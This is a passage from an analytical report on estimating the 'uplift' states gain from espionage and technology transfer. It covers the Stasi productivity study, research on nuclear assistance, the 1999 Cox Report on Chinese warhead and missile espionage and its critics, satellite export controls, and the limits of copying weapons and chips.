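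The experiment is little help in judging leaks about modern warheads, such as those at issue in the later dispute over Chinese espionage. The team thought its fission design was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one.

Livermore also had no second team working with stolen documents, so its experiment measured only the baseline. An experiment that measured uplift would give some teams the leaked material and similar teams only open sources, then compare how long they took. It would need several teams of each kind, since a single pair of physicists may just be unusually good or lucky.

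### Selection bias

Comparing many real cases avoids depending on one programme or one team, but introduces selection bias. Those who receive a technology usually differ from those who don't in ways that also affect the outcome, so a simple comparison wrongly attributes the effects of those existing differences to the technology.

In an invented world of 100 states, foreign help with nuclear weapons makes no difference. Twenty states are determined to build a bomb, and each has an even chance of succeeding. The other 80 never try. Suppliers help 16 of the determined states, which ask persistently, and four of the other 80.

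| Group | States | States that get the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Helped, determined | 16 | 8 |
| Helped, not determined | 4 | 0 |
| Not helped, determined | 4 | 2 |
| Not helped, not determined | 76 | 0 |

Eight of the 20 states that received help get the bomb (40 percent), compared with two of the 80 that received none (2.5 percent). Help therefore appears to make success 16 times as likely. Comparing determined states only with each other correctly shows that help had no effect, because half of them succeed with or without it.

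The bias can also run the other way. If suppliers mainly help states that are too weak to manage alone, the recipients may do worse than other states even though the help was valuable.

### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) made one of the most careful attempts to deal with this problem. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, they used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, to estimate how much its spying in the West helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

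Glitz and Meyersson describe the data in detail in an earlier version of the paper (2017), which has the same title. The Stasi's database recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants, with the date, source and keywords for each. The economists used the keywords to assign most of the items to 16 branches of industry. They then compared the flow of information into each branch with its total factor productivity, roughly how much the branch produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

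The basic calculation relates the information that arrived over three years to the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three:

change in gap = −0.049 × stolen items per million euros of output + effects of each side's own research, the starting gap, the branch and the year

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The minus sign means that more stolen information went with a smaller gap. In a branch that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation), the gap shrank by about 7 percentage points relative to other branches. *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary by the American technology think tank ITIF, gives the published article's figure as 7.3 points.

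The Stasi chose its targets, so selection could bias the estimate. Espionage would look less useful than it was if the Stasi spied hardest on industries that East German planners expected to fall behind, and more useful than it was if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had not planned. They first used only the flow expected from informants already in place in 1970. The Stasi could not easily reassign them, since an engineer with a long career at a chemicals firm was little use for spying on computers. They then looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect was about a third larger with the first method and about two and a half times as large with the second, though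 neither difference was statistically significant.

Neither method rules out every other explanation. West German counterintelligence might have worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest, in which case the loss of informants would coincide with rapid Western progress. The economists considered this possibility but found no evidence for it. As a check, they also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had no access to the Stasi's information. East German spying should not have helped those countries catch up with West Germany, and the economists found no sign that it had.

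Glitz and Meyersson estimated in the published article that, without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was a third of the West German level, for instance, it would have been about 29 percent without the spying. By this estimate, espionage produced a real gain but left most of the gap in place.

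The earlier version shows how much the estimate depends on the research East Germany would have done without espionage. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents of their own, so without it they would presumably have done more research. In the 2017 estimates, the productivity ratio would have been about 6 percent lower without espionage if this extra research is included, and about 8 percent lower if East German research is held at its actual level. An assessment that removes the stolen technology and leaves everything else unchanged will therefore exaggerate the uplift. Both figures are also well below the published 13.3 percent, even though the same economists were studying the same espionage programme, which suggests that such estimates are imprecise.

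The effect varied widely between industries. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, West German productivity was about 5.2 times the East German level in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the ratio would have been about 6.6 without espionage. The gap still widened between 1972 and 1989, but espionage probably kept it from widening much further.

A small number of items accounted for most of the benefit. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". A "very valuable" item had an estimated effect more than 70 times that of an average item. Information in the next two grades, which made up most of the graded material, had no statistically significant effect, but some items that the Stasi rated as low in value also appeared to help. In the Soviet records, officials also singled out a small share of the material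 as most significant.

Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to Western productivity. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps, the estimated effect was about 12 times as large as in the quarter with the largest gaps, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. This agrees with Gustafson's finding that the Soviets benefited most where their own skills were high. It suggests that analysts should not assume a very backward industry gains the most from a theft because it has the most to learn.

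The study's main limitation for a damage assessment is that it measures productivity and provides little evidence about weapons. The economists had no suitable output data for the military and aerospace sectors, so they left out keywords referring to those sectors. A stolen radar design could have been disastrous for NATO without showing up in these results. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists three reasons for caution in applying the findings today: East Germany faced a trade embargo that limited its legal alternatives to espionage, it ran a planned economy, and the way spies work has since changed.

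### Does nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons?

Studies of nuclear assistance examine a plainly military outcome but have very few cases. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected data on states from 1945 to 2000 to test whether those that received "sensitive" nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted help as sensitive if it involved designing or building weapons, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants that could produce such material. He did not count ordinary power reactors or scientific exchanges.

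Twelve states received sensitive nuclear assistance, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in the period. In 1958 Israel had only a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. It would very likely have taken longer without French help.

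After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without it. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent. This comparison suits a damage assessment better because it leaves out most of the countries that never wanted a bomb.

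The percentages are less exact than they look. The margins of error in the published results imply that assistance multiplied the risk by between about 2 and 28 across all states, and by between about 1.1 and 17 among states with programmes. Only nine countries have acquired the bomb, so better statistics could not narrow these ranges much. Domestic industry had an even larger estimated effect than foreign help, with states above a certain industrial threshold having about 30 times the risk of similar states below it.

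Kroenig recognised the selection problem and tried to reduce it by matching each recipient with the most similar state that had not received help. Before matching, recipients were above the industrial threshold in 75 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 23 percent for other states, and had a long-standing military rival in 76 percent, compared with 27 percent. Matching almost eliminated these differences, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 percent.

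However, matching controls only for measured characteristics. Two states can have the same income, industry and rivals while one government is far more determined to have a bomb, and that government will also try harder to get help. Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which countries that oppose proliferation still assist states that are considering weapons, partly to learn how competent those states' scientists are. If suppliers behave like this, assistance goes disproportionately to states with an interest in the bomb, and some of the extra risk among recipients would have existed without help.

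The data also treat very different amounts of help as the same. Egypt is listed as a recipient because of French assistance with plutonium extraction, yet Kroenig also uses it as an example of a state that failed to get the bomb for lack of substantial help. Both descriptions may be fair, but a yes-or-no variable counts Egypt's modest assistance the same as Israel's. The data also end too soon to show the effects of some later help. Libya and North Korea first received sensitive help in 1997, only three years before the data end, so North Korea's 2006 bomb test is not included.

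Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies civilian nuclear exports, argues that even peaceful assistance promotes proliferation. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, he cites Iran as an example of this unintended effect, since the United States supported its nuclear programme early on. Selection is a concern here too, because a government that is already considering weapons has good reason to ask for civilian technology. *Supply to Deny* accepts that recent research links many forms of assistance to weapons programmes, but argues that this research neglects how supplying nuclear technology has also helped efforts to prevent proliferation. The net effect of an export policy can therefore differ from the technical help that any one recipient gets from it.

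According to Kroenig, Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that states without long experience of their own would still struggle to build nuclear weapons after receiving technical assistance. In "Stop Helping Me" (2013), Montgomery found that assistance can even slow a programme down. This could happen, for example, if a government commits its best engineers to an imported plant they don't understand and neglects a simpler method they could have mastered.

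Selection could also bias these estimates. If struggling programmes look hardest for foreign help, recipients will tend to be slow even when the help speeds them up. To measure the effect of the help, a researcher would need to know how fast each programme was moving before it arrived, and governments hide that information.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because transfers can increase risk on average even if they save some recipients years and set others back by years. Pakistan and Libya both received enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was running, and Pakistan had probably assembled its first weapon by 1990. Libya gave up its programme without building one.

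## Testing the claims about China's nuclear and missile gains

In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of saving years of weapons work by stealing American nuclear secrets. By the end of that year, both the intelligence agencies and a group of outside experts had examined the accusation, so we can follow an official claim about uplift from the charge to independent review.

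The committee, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, began in June 1998 by investigating whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets while using them to launch commercial satellites. Its staff learned only in mid-October that China had obtained warhead secrets, according to *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* by John Spratt, one of four Democrats on the nine-member committee. The committee approved its classified report unanimously. A declassified version of nearly 900 pages followed on 25 May 1999, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*. The most alarming claims were about nuclear weapons, the part of the inquiry with the least research behind it. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) counted only 35 pages on nuclear weapons, compared with more than 600 on missiles, space and fast computers.

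### What the committee alleged

The Cox Committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads. The most important was the W-88, a compact warhead carried by missiles on Trident submarines. China's long-range missiles sat in fixed silos and carried huge warheads, roughly equivalent to American designs of the 1950s. China needed much lighter warheads for missiles small enough to travel on trucks or submarines, where an enemy would struggle to find them.

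The committee judged that the thefts had saved China "years of effort and resources" and kept it from pursuing approaches that would not have worked. The summary reprinted in Arms Control Today's *Cox Report Overview* went further, stating that China's design information was "on a par with our own" and that without the stolen secrets China could hardly have built and tested small warheads before it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

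Suspicion had begun with Chinese nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, which seemed intended to develop smaller warheads. In 1995 a Chinese "walk-in", someone who approaches an intelligence service uninvited, gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W-88. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* reports that the document dated from 1988 and included schematic drawings. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, and nobody has explained publicly why China would reveal its spying. American analysts still concluded that the design information was genuine.

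As a baseline for its claim of years saved, the committee argued that China's 45 nuclear tests were too few to develop advanced warheads unaided. The United States had conducted about 1,030, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210. The premise is reasonable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) explains that designers learn to make warheads small and light largely by testing them. But other countries' totals do not show how many tests China needed. The United States used its tests to develop dozens of different warheads. Britain conducted the same number as China and fielded compact warheads, but it had American design help, so it is an imperfect comparison too.

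The committee conceded that estimating the acceleration was "complicated because so much is unknown", including how good China's own designers were. The claim of "years" was a guess without an estimate of their ability.

### The damage assessment of April 1999

The classified Cox Report recommended a full damage assessment, and the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, appointed Robert Walpole to lead it. Walpole's team included intelligence analysts and weapons designers from the national laboratories. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Walpole told the team to distinguish what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence, and what they speculated from experience.

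*Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, published in Arms Control Today, gives the assessment team's unclassified conclusions. The team concluded that China had obtained through espionage classified information that "probably accelerated its program to develop future nuclear weapons". China had at least basic design information on several modern American reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The team did not know whether China had any blueprints, but thought Chinese designers were more likely to have used American information to guide their own work than to copy American weapons.

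The team found that Chinese collection "has not resulted in any apparent modernization" of deployed forces. It also listed the other sources China had used, including conferences, contacts with foreign scientists, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research, and concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

Six outside experts led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. In Arms Control Today's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*, they observed that China still had major gaps in its weapons programme. They also warned that leaks had become more harmful because the United States was doing less research and so was moving ahead of its imitators more slowly.

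The assessment and the Cox Report agree on more than the public debate suggested. Both held that espionage had helped China, and the committee wrote that the thefts did not immediately alter the strategic balance. They disagree about how much espionage helped and how certain that is. The committee asserted that China had saved years and nearly reached equality in design, while the intelligence team wrote "probably", gave no figure and reported "significant deficiencies" in the Chinese programme.

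The team's caution fits the evidence better. If designers combine a stolen dimension, a conference paper and the results of their own tests, nobody can measure the stolen dimension's contribution unless they know what the designers would have tried otherwise. But the published 1999 findings would be more useful if they included a range, however wide, for the time saved, as historians have offered for Klaus Fuchs's espionage. Without one, readers cannot tell whether "accelerated" means by months or by a decade.

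The assessment had little influence on the public debate, and by June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) was lamenting that it had been lost in a "political firestorm".

### What the Stanford critics checked

In December 1999 Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a long critique of the committee's report, edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, examined the claims about Chinese politics and strategy. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist, examined the claims about warheads, and Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert and aerospace executive, examined those about rockets. Marco Di Capua wrote about exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. He was not a disinterested judge, because he worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories the committee had criticised.

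Much of the critique consists of checking facts. The committee wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but it had deployed three types. The committee also linked China's long-range missiles to the American Titan through Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist the United States deported in 1955. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, pointed out that Qian left too early to have taken the Titan's design with him. The committee read one Chinese policy as subordinating the whole civilian economy to the military. Johnston found that the policy applied only to military-industrial enterprises, which employed about 7 percent of state industrial workers.

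Such mistakes are a reason to distrust the committee's unsupported statements, but they don't show that its main charge was false. The critics made mistakes too. Johnston and colleagues dated the damage assessment to 1998, months before Tenet commissioned it.

A more direct test was to check what was already public. The committee named three American computer codes that it said China had acquired, but Panofsky recognised them as reactor engineering codes available worldwide. The W-88's approximate size and explosive power were also in the open literature. But this test can only lower the estimate of what China gained. The intelligence agencies had concluded that some of the information in the walk-in's document was still classified, and Panofsky accepted that a genuine document of that kind would prove access to classified information.

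According to Spratt, the agencies' best estimate was that China had design information on only two warheads, the W-88 and the older W-70. For four others, it had classified data that fell short of design information, such as the ratio of a warhead's weight to its explosive power. The figure of seven warheads was therefore a poor guide to how much design work China could have skipped.

The critics also distinguished between obtaining information and using it. China obtained information on the W-70, a version of which was a neutron bomb, in the late 1970s and tested a neutron bomb in 1988. It had not deployed one, so even if the theft made the test possible, it added nothing to China's deployed forces. The evidence that China used information on the W-88 is mixed. Panofsky wrote that a device China tested in the 1990s might have used similar principles but was thought to be larger, and was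 "not even remotely a copy". Spratt shared many of Panofsky's doubts but called the device a derivative of the W-88.

Investigators never publicly established how the W-88 information leaked. They suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons codes onto an unclassified computer system. *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column, noted that prosecutors dated the copying to 1993 through 1997, after China tested its W-88-like device in September 1992. Lee pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information, and prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China.

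Panofsky argued that China could not field new warheads without nuclear tests, which the test ban treaty forbade. This is a strong objection to the idea that China could turn stolen files into new weapons after 1996. It is a weaker objection to the committee's main claim, that stolen information had helped China complete its tests before 1996, because a ban on later tests would not stop China from deploying a warhead it had already tested.

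### Whether better launchers meant better missiles

The satellite cases offer better evidence, because the companies' communications with China were documented. Two satellites built by Hughes were lost in December 1992 and January 1995 when Chinese Long March rockets failed. Hughes traced both failures to the fairing, the nose cover that shields a satellite during ascent, which was too weak for strong high-altitude winds. Chinese officials denied that their rocket was at fault, and China did not make full use of Hughes's advice until years after receiving it. After the first failure, Chinese engineers added rivets to the fairing instead of the structural reinforcement Hughes had suggested. One launch then succeeded, but the fairing failed again on the next launch of a Hughes satellite.

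The third failure, in February 1996, destroyed a satellite built by Loral. Chinese engineers blamed one part of the inertial measurement unit, which senses the rocket's motion for the guidance system, but some of the flight data did not fit that explanation. A broker insuring the next launch insisted on an independent review, which a Loral employee chaired. On 10 May the reviewers faxed China a preliminary report that suggested several possible causes, including a fault in a different part of the unit. Chinese engineers began investigating that part about ten days later and confirmed the fault in October.

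The Cox Committee credited the reviewers with discovering the true fault. Franklin thought the Chinese would probably have found it anyway, since their own data contradicted their first explanation. He agreed with a US government review of July 1998, which found that China may have discovered the fault "more quickly" because of the report. On that view, the uplift was the time between October 1996 and whenever Chinese engineers would have found the fault alone. That might have been months, but nobody can say exactly.

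Technology that improves a satellite launcher may not improve a missile. Long March rockets and China's long-range missiles shared some technology, but the committee acknowledged that a ballistic missile was unlikely to need a fairing like the one Hughes had analysed. It did think China could adapt the corrected guidance unit for its new truck-mobile missile, the DF-31. Franklin doubted this, because a solid-fuelled missile accelerates harder than a satellite launcher and has to survive being driven around.

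Spratt reported that the committee had found possible gains in reliability but none in range, payload or accuracy. If China had 20 missiles and their reliability rose from 80 to 90 percent (invented figures), it could expect 18 to work instead of 16. The help would then be worth roughly as much as two or three more missiles at the original reliability.

The most transferable lesson may have been how to investigate a failure. Franklin thought Chinese engineers could learn from the reviewers' insistence that an explanation account for all the flight data. Norman Dicks, the committee's senior Democrat, similarly told a Senate hearing that China had "learned a lot about how we do failure analysis". This tacit knowledge could improve missiles as well as launchers, but no document would record by how much.

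The penalties against Loral and Hughes do not show whether China gained militarily, because they concerned unlicensed exports, which are an offence whether or not the recipient benefits. Loral conceded that it had sent the report without government approval, according to the Congressional Research Service, though both companies denied breaking export rules. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

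### The committee's defence and Garwin's argument

Cox and Dicks defended their findings before the Senate the day after publication, months before the Stanford critique appeared. They made a more careful case there than in their overview (transcript in Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *An Examination of the Report of the House Select Committee*, 2000). Dicks stressed that China had tested warheads using stolen information but had "not yet deployed anything". He expected it to use some of that information if it fielded a mobile missile.

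Cox argued that the main harm lay 10 or 15 years ahead. He admitted that nobody had seen China exploit security lapses at its launch sites, but thought it reasonable to infer that it had, given how aggressively it spied elsewhere. Both men also said that classification prevented them from discussing some of their evidence.

Secrecy can reasonably explain gaps in the published evidence. Assuming that a spy used every available opportunity is sensible for a security official but a poor basis for estimating uplift, because it treats every opportunity as a successful theft of useful information. According to Spratt, Dicks himself called the report a "worst case scenario". Cox disagreed, saying the committee had watered down its assumptions to win bipartisan support.

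In *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, the physicist Richard Garwin asked what China could do with the information that it could not have done otherwise, and whether it mattered. He concluded that China would not reproduce the W-88 even if it had every detail. The warhead fits inside a narrow cone, which makes it very accurate as it falls through winds. The United States wanted that accuracy to destroy missile silos, but China's strategy was to threaten cities with retaliation, which requires much less accuracy.

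The narrow cone also has drawbacks, since designers must either put heavy ballast in its nose or make the warhead thin enough to sit far forward. China would also have needed new electronics, fuzes and equipment for storing tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion. Garwin doubted that China would want several warheads on each missile, because they make the missile a more tempting target and cheap decoy balloons would be a better way to get past American missile defences.

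This is a convincing case against copying, but neither official account depended on copying. The intelligence team thought China was more likely to borrow ideas, and the committee accepted that an exact replica would be difficult. Borrowed ideas could help designers make a small warhead of a different shape. Garwin's more relevant claim was that China could have built adequate warheads for mobile missiles from its own technology and long-declassified facts. He had the expertise to judge this, but like the committee, he was estimating the ability of foreign designers whose work he could not see.

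### What China deployed later

The committee forecast that the DF-31 might fly in 1999 and enter service as early as 2002. China first tested the missile in flight in August 1999, but US officials did not consider it operational until about 2006. The DF-31A, which could reach most of the continental United States, followed about a year later. The committee was right that China would field mobile missiles with smaller warheads, but it expected them too early.

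The sceptics' forecasts held up for about a decade. Panofsky had expected China's force of about 20 missiles able to reach the United States to no more than double in that time, which is roughly what happened. China's build-up then went much further than he or Garwin had anticipated. The Pentagon reported in 2015 that China had put multiple warheads on some of its old silo-based DF-5 missiles. In 2019 China paraded the DF-41, a larger mobile missile that US officials believe can carry several warheads, and then began building hundreds of new silos. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads.

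China's deployment of multiple warheads after the thefts does not prove that Cox was right, because the thefts may not have caused it. The 1999 assessment found that China had been able to put multiple warheads on its large silo missile "for many years" and had chosen not to, so its later decision to do so may have reflected a change in strategy. The DF-41 is closer to what the assessment warned about, since the team thought that American information could help China develop multiple warheads for a mobile missile. By 2019, however, Chinese engineers had had more than two decades of their own research and far better computers, so the contribution of the thefts is even harder to isolate than it was in 1999.

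The DF-31's late arrival doesn't prove that the thefts were worthless either. China finished nuclear testing in July 1996, but the missile took another ten years. The missile, rather than the warhead, may therefore have been the bottleneck, as plutonium may have been for the first Soviet bomb.

The test ban complicates this. Suppose that without stolen information China's small warhead would have been ready to test in 1998. If China had still stopped testing in 1996, it might have had no proven small warhead, and the information would have been worth far more than the two years it saved. This is the best version of the committee's argument, but it depends on China treating 1996 as a fixed deadline. China continued testing until less than two months before it signed the treaty, and it might have signed later if its warhead had not been ready. Only Chinese design records or candid testimony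 from the designers could show whether China was more likely to stop in 1996 or delay signing.

The committee's claim about rocket reliability has held up better. After another failure in August 1996, Long March rockets flew without one from that October until August 2009. The improvement began just as the reviews ended, but China was also overhauling its design reviews, environmental testing and quality control, which the string of failures would have pushed it to do anyway. The record supports the claim that Chinese launchers became more reliable, but it doesn't show how much Hughes and Loral contributed or whether missiles improved as well.

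### The cost of tighter satellite controls

Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports before anyone had finished estimating the damage. In September 1998, while the committee was still taking evidence, allies of its members added the new rules to the annual defence bill, which became law that October. In March 1999, the law moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which treated them as munitions. Companies needed a licence to take part in any investigation of a launch failure, and had to pay for Pentagon staff to monitor their dealings with foreign launch providers.

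Franklin complained that Congress had held no hearings on the change. The law was aimed mainly at China and exempted allies from some provisions, but the State Department also applied the new licensing procedures to sales to France and Canada. Universities building research satellites had to register as munitions contractors, and Stanford withdrew from one international project rather than register. Franklin predicted that European and Asian manufacturers would take business from American ones.

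The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue did fall, from around 60 percent in the late 1990s to around 40 percent in the mid-2000s by industry counts. Manufacturers blamed the controls, and direct evidence supports part of their case. A European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, began selling communications satellites without American-controlled parts. China launched several of them, so the controls had not kept such satellites off Chinese rockets.

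The fall also had other causes. The telecommunications bust after 2000 cut orders for commercial satellites, the market in which American firms had done best, and European manufacturers were improving with government support. The revenue figures also include military satellites, so the American share rises and falls with the Pentagon's purchases. Critics who blamed the new law for the entire fall made the same mistake as the committee by attributing everything that happened afterwards to one cause.

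In 2009 Congress asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of relaxing the rules on satellite exports. Their final report, known as the Section 1248 report after the provision that required it, appeared in April 2012. It concluded that most communications satellites, and remote-sensing satellites below certain levels of performance, could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security. Much of the technology was widely available abroad, so treating it as munitions burdened American companies and allies for little benefit.

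The departments did not extend this reasoning to China. They recommended keeping the bans on exporting satellites there and launching them on Chinese rockets. Foreign availability weakens the case for controlling a satellite that a customer can buy elsewhere, but it is less relevant to the engineering advice that a satellite maker and a launch crew exchange after a failure. In January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to change the satellite rules. Most commercial communications satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in 2014, but the restrictions on China stayed in place.

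## Turning acquired technology into working weapons

Chinese rocket engineers could use the Loral reviewers' advice because they already built rockets and had their own flight data to check it against. A stolen design for something a country has never made is much harder to use. Absorbing a technology can take five steps, and engineers can fail at any of them.

Engineers copying an item start by working out how it functions and why its designers built it that way. Drawings usually give dimensions without reasons, so the engineers may not know which dimensions matter. They then need to obtain the materials and parts. When Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber in the 1940s, they had to recalculate much of the structure because Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses that did not match the American ones.

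Making an item in quantity is often harder than making one. The National Academies panel thought that copying dense computer chips was generally unproductive, because success depended more on the factory's process than on anything an engineer could see in the chip. A good copy also has to work inside a weapon. Gilli and Gilli reported in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that China reverse-engineered its J-15 naval fighter from a Russian design, but the engines are so weak that the plane can take off from a carrier's ski-jump only with half its fuel or just four missiles. Finally, people have to learn to use the weapon. Soviet pilots secretly flew many of the MiG-15 fighter missions in the Korean War because Chinese and North Korean pilots were still learning.

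In the basic formula, the chance of absorption is the chance of completing every step the item requires. If each of the five steps had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of success and the steps were independent, a rival would complete all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). In practice, a country that is good at one step tends to be good at the others, so the true figure would lie between 33 and 80 percent.

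Some acquisitions require few of the steps. A factory that installs a foreign machine tool has to run and maintain it, but does not have to build another.

### What documents leave out

Complete drawings are not enough to build a working weapon, mainly because the work also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons design. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

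MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. In the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, designers said that a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything designers knew, but found he could not. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the interviewees had a stake in the answer, since some of the same testimony had been used to campaign against a ban on nuclear testing.

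Attempts to copy the bomb provide evidence independent of the designers' testimony. Britain began copying the American plutonium bomb in 1947. More than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a working manual from memory. The work still took five years, longer than the original project. The planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all atomic research, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The Soviets had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans.

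These times make copying the design look harder than it was. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, which may have taken longer than the copying, and the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. But he was defending his own team's reputation, and Kurchatov's letter suggests the opposite.

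However, the first test by each new nuclear state appears to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted was awkward for a strong version of their theory about tacit knowledge. The Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also produced a credible design from open literature. Copiers who lacked tacit knowledge seem to have needed a great deal of practical engineering work, but this did not stop them.

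A country can lose the ability to make something it invented. Gilli and Gilli give the example of a material for American warheads, codenamed Fogbank. By the 2000s the United States could no longer make it, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took about ten years and more than $90 million.

### Know-how or hardware

The Defense Science Board's 1976 study turned this reasoning into an export policy. It is known as the Bucy report after its chairman, Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force ranked types of transfer by how actively the seller teaches the buyer. It put turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over in running order, near the top, along with licences that include extensive training. Finished products sold without instruction ranked near the bottom. The task force wanted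 governments to concentrate on know-how and keystone equipment and to worry less about most products.

This view suited companies that hoped to sell more products abroad while guarding their methods, and much of the task force came from industry. It was still a good summary of how companies learn to make things, and it became the prevalent view in Washington, according to the National Academies panel.

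The Office of the Secretary of Defense put much more weight on equipment in its 1985 white paper. It reported that the Soviet foreign trade ministry and intelligence services ran a programme, separate from the Military-Industrial Commission's collecting, to buy production and test machines in larger numbers and install them directly in factories. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

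This programme is a good argument against Bucy's ranking, because a Soviet factory could benefit from a machine that no Soviet engineer knew how to build. A machine also contains some of its makers' skill. A good automatic tester, for instance, finds faulty chips even if the operator doesn't know how its designers chose the tests.

But the benefit was temporary unless the Soviets could also make replacements. They also often used imported equipment badly. Merton quotes a 1969 CIA judgement that the Soviet system was slow to introduce foreign plants and equipment and made them less effective. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly, because industry struggled to absorb it.

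### Why copied chips stayed behind

Soviet industry copied American microelectronics for more than two decades. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller recounts that in the early 1960s a Soviet electronics official was shown a new Texas Instruments chip and told an engineer to copy it exactly within three months. Later the Soviets modelled their Ryad computers on IBM's 360 and 370 series closely enough to use IBM's software.

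Even after this copying, the Soviet semiconductor industry remained years behind, though estimates of the gap differ. A 1986 CIA report put it at eight to nine years, according to Merton, while the white paper put it at four to six. The two may have measured different things, since a laboratory can make a few advanced chips years before a factory can produce them reliably.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country needs six months to obtain a new foreign chip, three years to reproduce it and another 18 months to reach mass production. It would remain five years behind, however many chips its spies stole. When the number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, a five-year lag meant roughly a sixfold disadvantage in transistor count (2 to the power of 2.5 is 5.7). To catch up, the country would have to shorten these steps or start designing its own chips before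 the foreign ones appeared.

The National Academies panel thought that dependence on generally outdated Western technology, together with the problems of Soviet science, might have maintained or even widened the lag. This is plausible, because engineers who spend their careers reproducing other people's chips get little practice designing new ones. It also fits the East German patent figures.

It is much harder to show that the Soviets would have done better on their own. CIA analysts thought that imported technology had narrowed the semiconductor gap, and they blamed the remaining gap mainly on Soviet production and management. Both views could be right if copying helped in the short run but weakened Soviet design skills in the long run. A constant gap also means the copier is advancing as fast as the leader, which in microelectronics was very fast.

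The lag may not be the best measure for a damage assessment. A missile does not need the newest chip, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the Soviets had already reached "adequacy" in nearly all important military technologies. An old American chip could therefore improve a Soviet weapon considerably even if Soviet industry remained just as far behind.

### The Bryant grinders

The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Springfield, Vermont, made the ball-bearing grinders that became the standard example of keystone equipment. The machines ground the tiny, very precise bearings used in gyroscopes and other instruments. The US government blocked a sale to the Soviet Union in 1961 after objections from the Pentagon and a Senate subcommittee, then approved the sale of more than 160 machines in 1972. The Soviets soon deployed a new generation of multiple-warhead missiles, and critics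 said American grinders had made them accurate.

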